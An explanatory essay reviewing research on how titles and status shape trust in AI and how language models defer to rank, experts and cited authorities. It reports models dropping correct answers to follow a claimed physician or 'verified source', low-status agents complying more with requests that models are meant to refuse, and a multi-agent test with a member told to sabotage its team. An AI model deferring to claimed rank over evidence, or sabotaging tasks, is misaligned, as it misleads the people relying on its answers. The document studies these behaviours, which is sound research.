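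*What's in a Name?* found that the title "teammate" had mixed effects. The AI's agency rating was 4.68 when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called "support", a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The label made no difference to how students rated a human newcomer. In another experiment, with 505 students, the AI seemed to have more agency and more conscious experience when it was called a "teammate" than when it was called a "tool".

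The article then splits the label's effect on acceptance into a part that runs through perceived agency and a part that doesn't.

| Rating of the AI | Effect through agency | Effect not explained by perceived mind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums are approximate because they leave out any effect that runs through conscious experience, but they suggest that the students were, if anything, slightly less keen on the teammate than on the tool. The experimenters randomised only the label, not how much agency students saw in the AI, and students who see more agency in a program may differ in other ways, such as liking technology. The overall effect of the label is therefore a safer guide than the positive path, which the article presents as a potential benefit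 of collaborative labels. Checks on attention and comprehension also removed many participants from the experiments. Only 505 of 950 students remained in the second experiment, and they may have read the label more carefully than most employees would.

"Teammate" is the title of an equal, so these results don't show how people would respond to a machine called "senior" or "expert". *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) is closer to that question. It compared advice in the style of an expert, an AI and a peer, labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Without labels, people thought the source of the AI-style advice was more knowledgeable than the source of the expert-style advice, but also more likely to mislead them. They intended to rely on the two about equally.

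If an expert label had a strong effect, adding labels should have changed that balance. Correct labels barely changed the gap in intended reliance (−0.02). Wrong labels shifted it by −0.27 against the expert-style advice, as expected if the word "expert" helps a little. Neither change was statistically significant, and people stated their intentions rather than investing money.

### Robot supervisors and robot peers

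Researchers have to observe what people do to test the last condition. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) gave 292 students a partner called Chip, who was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or a robot in a silver box. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. This made nine combinations, with 32 or 33 students in each. The man who played the human Chip also operated the robots from hiding and spoke through them.

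The student read out a list of parts, Chip said which drawer they were in, and the student put them in a bin on Chip's tray. The experimenters built in five snags, such as a shortage of connectors in the right colour. They measured reliance on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how consistently students consulted Chip about these snags. Afterwards, all the students saw the same invented scores, which included failures and successes, and rated how much credit and blame their partner deserved on seven-point scales.

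| Partner | Label | Reliance | Credit | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Robot | Peer | 4.60 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Robot | Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| Human | Subordinate | 4.69 | 4.51 | 3.20 |
| Human | Peer | 4.81 | 4.76 | 3.12 |
| Human | Supervisor | 4.69 | 4.35 | 3.50 |

Hinds and colleagues expected students to rely most on the robot supervisor, but students relied on it slightly less than on the other robots. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Its margin of error implies that the supervisor label raised reliance by no more than about 0.12 points, if at all. Students with a supervisor for a partner said they had less of a leading role, which shows that they had noticed the label.

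The lower half of the table shows that the human supervisor gained no reliance either. Since the experiment didn't produce the usual effect of status even between people, it can't show that titles work differently for robots. Average reliance was 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for a title to raise it. Everyone also had a good reason to consult Chip, who knew where the parts were. And it must have been hard to see Chip as a supervisor while he held the tray and waited for the student to read out the next item.

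Students gave the robot labeled a supervisor significantly less credit and more blame than the other robots. Human supervisors also got more blame, but the increase was about half as large. Hinds and colleagues compare this with the comic strip *Dilbert*, in which the boss is incompetent. Students may resent anyone who holds a title without showing the skill for it, and the mismatch may just be more obvious with a robot.

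Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, measured whether people changed their answers to hard memory and attention tasks after a humanoid robot called Pepper suggested different ones. This method is close to the two-answer procedure. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and more persuasive when it controlled rewards than when it controlled penalties.

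According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Pepper played the researcher in the authority condition, and participants dealt only with the robot. In the peer condition, Saunderson appeared as the researcher and Pepper helped participants with the tasks. The conditions therefore differed in more than the robot's rank. A helper supervised by a human scientist may seem more trustworthy than a robot that runs an experiment alone. The study also had only 32 participants. If they were split evenly between the conditions, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

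The comparison of rewards with penalties is also flawed because everyone did the tasks with rewards first. They may have listened less in the second round, with penalties, because they were tired or had become more confident. Even without this flaw, the comparison would concern power rather than status, since it involves control over money.

Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, may have found its behaviour domineering, or may have felt that it threatened their independence. The aversion seemed stronger among men. Earlier work partly supports the idea that a commanding manner puts some people off. When Nass and Reeves gave students survival advice from either an assertive or a hesitant computer, students with dominant personalities preferred the assertive one and submissive students preferred the hesitant one. But an authoritative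 manner can evidently help on some tasks, even if a title doesn't. Hinds and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment in which people complied more with a serious, authoritative robot than with a playful one when the task was serious.

### An AI employee on the organisation chart

Wiles and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on how carefully managers check an AI's work. The managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Finance managers checked budgets, and the others checked job descriptions. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest read that they came from a human employee called Alex. Both employees were described as reporting to the manager. The analysis covers 813 managers.

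The experiment tests whether people treat the same work differently when the machine that produced it has a position. It doesn't test the effect of high rank, because ALEX-3 was a subordinate.

Across all managers, the label had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues then looked separately at managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table's figure for each label is this group's average for the AI tool plus the label's estimated effect.

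| Managers whose firms list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |

Managers' accuracy score was 16% lower for the AI employee than for the AI tool. The score combines the share of errors they caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. The share of responsibility that managers gave to the AI rose from 19% to 27%.

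Press coverage has made this result sound more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the research team, reports an 18% fall without mentioning that it occurred only in a subgroup. About 23% of the managers belonged to that subgroup, or roughly 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by their use of AI, industry or company size, which makes it less likely that one of these, rather than the charts, explains the result. But the firms chose whether to list AI agents, so their managers may differ in other ways.

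The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier. People have good reason to check a new tool more carefully than a system whose work they have seen for six months. This difference could explain part of the gap between the AI employee and the AI tool, but not why managers checked ALEX-3's work less well than Alex's, since Alex had also been there for six months.

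Even if the effect is real, it doesn't look like deference. A manager who trusted ALEX-3's judgment more because of its position should have seen less need for a second check, yet these managers asked for one more often. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told the trade publication HCAMag that managers don't necessarily think the work is good, but feel that "it's already not my job". On this account, the label made them feel less responsible for the errors. The requests for review may also have been good decisions. Managers who requested a review earned money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them, so those who had checked badly were right to request one.

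The same article mentions another possibility, that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. If so, they take the system's position as a sign that somebody has tested it. Whether this is reasonable depends on what checks the firm made before it put the system on the organisation chart.

### Status and earned trust

Trust in a person or machine is earned when it is based on how well they have handled similar questions. A driver who follows a route planner because its last two hundred routes were good is relying on earned trust, and a new title for the planner should not affect his decision. If he follows it because the company calls it the chief planner, he is responding to status. It is hard for an observer to tell which reason he has, because he takes the same road either way.

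A title is usually weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Surgeons must pass exams to earn their title, but a manager can rename a program in a minute without testing it. A driver could infer something about a system's ability from the title "chief planner" if the company gave it only to systems that had beaten its human planners in a long trial. Without such a requirement, the title would be little evidence of ability.

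A machine with neither a title nor a good record can also influence people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an experiment in which people discussed questions with a human adviser or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants rated the model as more persuasive than the human, both when the advice was helpful (6.0 to 4.5) and when it was mixed (5.3 to 4.4). They learned the adviser's actual identity in the debriefing, so the ratings probably reflect how the advisers argued more than any label.

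Participants noticed the difference in quality. They rated the model's reliability at 5.4 when its advice was helpful and 4.0 when it was mixed, close to the 3.8 they gave a human whose advice was mixed. They thought poor advisers were much less reliable than good ones but only a little less persuasive. A fluent argument can therefore change people's answers even when they doubt the source, and an experimenter who saw only the changed answers could mistake this for deference.

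Whether to follow a machine depends on the task, because current AI systems outperform specialists at some tasks and fall short of ordinary professional standards at others. Suppose the driver is right 60% of the time, both about which of two roads will be faster and about whether a bridge is open. The program is right 90% of the time about traffic but only 50% of the time about bridges, because its records are out of date. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree, the program is right 86% of the time about traffic and 40% of the time about bridges. The driver should therefore follow the program on traffic and his own judgment on bridges. Deferring to the chief planner on both would sometimes take him to a closed bridge, while ignoring it on both would put him on the slower road more often.

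People also defer to a person with an impressive title when a machine is more accurate. Hinds and colleagues cite a 2002 report that patients preferred a cardiologist's reading of their heart tracings even when an automated system gave correct answers 20% more often.

An experimenter could separate the effect of status from that of earned trust by giving people the same program, named either "trainee planner" or "senior planner", and showing them no track record, a short one or a long one. If the title affects people just as much after they have seen several hundred results, they are responding to it for some reason besides not knowing how well the program performs.

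### Guessing what else a machine can do

A machine's reputation, even if well earned, is a guide only to the tasks on which the machine earned it. People can extend another person's reputation somewhat to other tasks, because human abilities tend to go together, but doing the same with a language model works badly.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model's performance on one question changes people's beliefs about how it will answer another. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted well from one task to another when judging a human, but poorly when judging a language model. The article also cites Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people assume the same tasks are hard for a model as for humans.

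People who judge a language model as they would a person can trust it too much or too little. Suppose that 99% of people who can work out a complicated tax bill can also count the items on a receipt, but only 80% of language models that can work out the bill can count the items. An accountant who sees a model get the tax right, and judges it as she would a person, will expect a 1% chance that it can't count the items, when the chance is really 20%. If she sees it miscount first, she may conclude that it can't do taxes and give up a tool that would have helped her.

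According to the burden-of-proof assumption, people treat a high-status job as a sign of ability at other tasks, and the accountant treats one success in much the same way. A surgeon's abilities at different tasks really are correlated, though less than people assume, but a language model's may be correlated much more weakly than people expect, or in a pattern they don't recognise. A human job title could make this worse. Anyone promoted to senior accountant can presumably do what a junior accountant does, so people may assume the same of a program with that title. This is a guess, since these experiments tested how people respond to success and failure, not to titles.

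Misjudging where a model is reliable can lead to worse work. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to the language model GPT-4. The model did well on some tasks and badly on others that looked similar, a pattern the researchers named the "jagged technological frontier". On a task beyond the frontier, access to the model could make the consultants' work worse, even though they were trained professionals working in their own field and should have been better able than most people to spot a bad answer.

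One remedy is to have the machine give advice only when the advice is likely to help the person who receives it. Noti and Chen (2023) designed such a system and found that it can improve people's decisions. For the driver, this would mean a program that plans his route through the traffic but leaves him to judge whether the bridge is open.

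## Do language models defer to rank?

Suppose the depot's route planner is a language model that reads messages from staff. The driver, who is parked in front of the bridge, writes that it is closed, and the regional director writes that it is open. If the model sends the next bus across because the director said so, it is deferring to rank, much like a juror who gives in to a surgeon. The model defers in this sense if its answer changes with the speaker's title, whether or not it has any feelings about directors.

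### Why a model might copy people

Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. In that text, nurses agree with doctors and trainees agree with their managers, so a model has to reproduce this deference to predict the text well. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini says models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation".

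Later training teaches models to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, which may also teach them to go along with whoever the prompt puts in charge. Or a model may treat "expert" as a sign that an answer is probably right, which is often sensible. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, point out that models don't face embarrassment or need approval, so they lack some of the reasons people have for yielding. A model could still pick up the habit from the writing of people who had those reasons.

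As with people, a good test would attach different labels to the same answer, using labels that are unrelated to accuracy on the question. The prompt also shouldn't include instructions about whom to follow. None of the experiments below fully meets these conditions.

### Senior experts and junior trainees

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted the two-answer procedure for pairs of models. Each pair went through four steps:

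1. Both models read the same film review and rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1.
2. Each receives a description of its partner's background.
3. Each sees both ratings.
4. Each gives a final rating, after a reminder that considering a partner's judgment is legitimate and that only accuracy matters.

Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's. The stronger model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the weaker was the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials, all with fresh copies of the models.

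| One model | Moved | Its partner | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | 24% | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal title | 42% | GPT-4.1-nano, equal title | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | 37% | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal title | 76% | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal title | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, no title | 76% | GPT-3.5-turbo, no title | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 77% | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 74% |

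The 35-point gap between the identical models is far too large to be chance. It probably understates the effect, because the percentages include trials where the first ratings already agreed and neither model could move closer. The junior moved in 59% of trials, so the two must have disagreed in at least that many, and the senior moved in at most 41% of the trials where they disagreed.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The full titles were "senior expert and team leader" and "junior trainee", which combine rank with skill at the task. The prompts also stated whose judgment "takes precedence", so a trainee model that changes its judgment may just be following an instruction. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). Barkett concludes that these models respond mainly to explicit statements about authority. That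 seems right, but it makes the 35-point gap a poor measure of deference to status.

### Did ability override the titles?

Barkett also concludes that differences in ability outweigh titles. When titles were equal, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its position in 78% of trials with a more capable partner, while GPT-4.1-nano did so in 44% of trials with a copy of itself. Barkett attributes the difference to the partner's greater ability.

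But the stronger model moved almost as often (76%) when its partner was the weaker one. If ability decided who yielded, it should have moved much less. The models also had little information about which of them was more capable, because the prompts didn't name the partner's model and a single rating reveals very little.

I think there is a simpler explanation. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, so neither has a different rating to move towards, while two different models will disagree more often. GPT-3.5-turbo also barely responded to titles, moving in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its title. When Barkett reversed the titles, GPT-3.5-turbo got the senior one, so it had little effect. Pairing a senior GPT-3.5-turbo with a junior copy of itself would test this, but Barkett paired only GPT-4.1-nano with itself.

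The thesis contrasts these results with human behaviour, in which status can override signs of competence. However, status characteristics theory predicts that a known, relevant skill will usually outweigh an irrelevant status. If the models had been told which of them was abler and had deferred to that one, they would have behaved roughly as the theory says people do. But they were given only the titles, so the theory predicts that the senior model should have had more influence even when it was the weaker one. GPT-3.5-turbo departs from the human pattern because it ignored its title.

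Barkett also claims that models, unlike people, don't carry status from one field to another. The experiment can't show this, because every description concerned expertise in judging the sentiment of text. A test would need raters whose status comes from another field, such as a senior and a junior surgeon rating films.

Changing a rating isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two equally good raters make independent errors, the average of their ratings has a typical error about 29% smaller than either rating alone, so both should move toward it. On that assumption, the senior model was wrong to keep its rating. The measure also treats a shift from 0.70 to 0.72 the same as fully adopting the other model's rating.

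### Principals and teachers

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had pairs of agents hold whole conversations in one of 14 sets of unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. Human raters agreed that 96.5% of the pairs they saw were unequal. In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind over 10 to 15 turns, starting from an argument in an existing set of dialogues. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion had succeeded, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time.

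| Model | Success of low-status persuader | Success of high-status persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% |

High-status persuaders did better with all six models, but only by 2 to 6 points. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, overstates this difference by reporting that agents were "much more likely" to yield to a high-status persona.

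Some of the gap may have come from the persuader, because each agent wrote its own lines after a fixed opening. An agent playing a principal may argue more confidently than one playing a teacher, and GPT-5 did say "we" more and "I" less in the high-status roles. Swapping the roles also changed the listener's status, so the low-status listeners may have yielded more, or the high-status ones may have resisted more, as Barkett's senior model did. Testing a pair of equals would have helped separate these explanations. Vijjini and colleagues also matched the roles to relevant topics, so a chief financial officer's higher rank might be a fair sign that they know more about finance than an accountant does.

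They suggest that larger models resist status better. The table fits that, and so do comparisons within two other families. The gap falls from 4.7 points for a small Qwen model to 1.8 for a large one, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between two Mistral models. But an appendix gives different figures for the same test. There, the high-status persuader succeeds with Llama 3.1 70B 20.9% to 22.5% of the time, depending on how long the conversation has run, and the gap is over 5 points. GPT-4.1's gap is about 6 points. On those figures, only GPT-5 clearly does better than the small models.

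The low-ranking agents were also somewhat more likely to go along with requests that models are supposed to refuse.

When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no authority bias, the gap between high-status and low-status persuaders almost vanished, with success rates of 1.8% and 1.6%. But the instruction seems to have made the model nearly impossible to persuade, whereas an unbiased listener would still change its mind for a good argument.

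To find the source of the bias, they compared two models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The gap barely changed, going from 3.4 to 3.8 points in one model and from 2.7 to 2.9 in the other, which is evidence against preference tuning as the source. It doesn't show that the bias comes from human text, though, because both models had already learned to follow instructions before preference tuning.

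### Style matching in both directions

In human conversation, people of lower status tend to adapt their style to those of higher status more than the reverse. Vijjini and colleagues looked for this adaptation in the use of eight kinds of common words, such as articles and pronouns. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words with other principals, and 4% of a teacher's with other teachers. When the two talk to each other, each counts as adapting if their percentage moves toward the other's usual one.

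In the four models that weren't from OpenAI, both speakers adapted on between six and just over seven of the eight kinds of word. Vijjini and colleagues call this pattern mutual coordination. Low-status speakers adapted slightly more, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Science News nevertheless reports that lower-status agents were more likely to adapt.

"Accommodation" may be the wrong name for this, because the Llama 3.1 8B agents seem to have swapped styles, which isn't how people usually accommodate each other. If the principal and the teacher both ended up using 2% pronouns, the measure would count only the teacher as adapting. It counts both only if they cross over, so that the principal uses more pronouns than the teacher. Llama's averages (7.1 and 6.7) imply that this happened for at least 5.8 of the eight kinds of word, though the swap might be a quirk of the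 measure. The OpenAI models scored about 4 out of 8 for both speakers, which is what complete convergence, or chance, would produce.

### Experts, physicians and verified sources

Experiments that change only a short label give clearer results. Bajaj and Tiganj asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. The answer was right half the time, whatever its source. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16.0% if they were other language models. Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Experts had a similar advantage over both groups on reasoning and moral questions.

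The label clearly matters, but following it was reasonable, because the models couldn't tell from a prompt that the experts were right only half the time. If nine real experts were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would almost never all be wrong together. A model that believed the prompt should therefore have followed them far more often than these models did. The S2/Q2 participants also reasoned sensibly from information the experimenters had made up.

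*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied the rank of the person endorsing an answer across four levels in mathematics, law and medicine. Endorsements of wrong answers generally reduced accuracy more as the endorser's rank rose. One small reasoning model got 54% of medical exam questions right unaided. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. It also fell by 13 points when the first-year student endorsed the right answer. The model seems to have treated a beginner's endorsement as a reason to choose a different answer.

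In a follow-up with three small models, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) asked whether the physician's hint changes what the model represents internally or only what it says, a distinction similar to that between acceptance and compliance in people. They trained a classifier to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On questions where the model gave in, the classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers. They conclude that the hint erases the knowledge.

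I'm not convinced. Late in its processing a model is preparing to output a letter, so the classifier may only have detected which letter was coming. One of the paper's examples looks more like compliance, because the model worked out the correct urine values for a diabetic patient and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

A physician's rank is relevant to medicine, so these experiments can't show whether models defer to irrelevant status. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a simulated court case that varies the prestige of an expert witness's university. This change shifts people's ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by about 1.5 points, and it shifted the three tested models' ratings by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The evidence is thin, but models may give a university's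 prestige less weight than people do.

Newer models still follow labels that claim reliability. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no such effect, so training on human text doesn't make this inevitable. In the five open models, a hedged note overturned fewer answers than one citing the verified source, so the note's wording mattered, not just its presence.

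In most of the models, a verified source had more influence than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra also found that the two kinds of influence are partly separate inside a model. When they removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a cited source from one Qwen model, agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 points, but agreement with wrong users fell by only 17. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as likely to agree with an incorrect document.

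A model's certainty also matters. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that a user's claim to expertise made some models more likely to give way in general. With GPT-5.4, the claim only made the rate of giving way rise more steeply as the model became less certain. This is closer to how the bus driver should treat someone he has good reason to think is better informed. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), versions of Qwen 3 that reason step by step were more accurate on medical questions but less able to resist a claimed expert, apparently because they used the reasoning to justify the expert's answer.

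### Teams that won't follow their expert

Although models readily follow a note from an expert, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of models fail to follow their best member. Four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In some versions of the Moon Survival task and a similar one set at sea, only one model had the experts' reasoning. Even when the prompt identified that model, the team did worse than the model would have done alone. On five sets of difficult questions, where some teams included stronger models such as GPT-5, teams fell short of their best member by 6% to 41%. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

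In the transcripts, the models compromise between expert and non-expert views. This fits Barkett's finding that both members of a mixed pair usually changed their positions when neither had the higher title. It needn't conflict with the experiments on labels, where an expert's answer was a single line that nobody disputed. An expert in a team faces three colleagues with other views and may compromise too.

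Compromise did make the teams hard to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to make the team fail, performance hardly suffered. If a depot let four models discuss the bridge, the group might therefore be fairly safe from one that repeated the director's mistake, but the other three could also outvote the only one that had read the driver's message.
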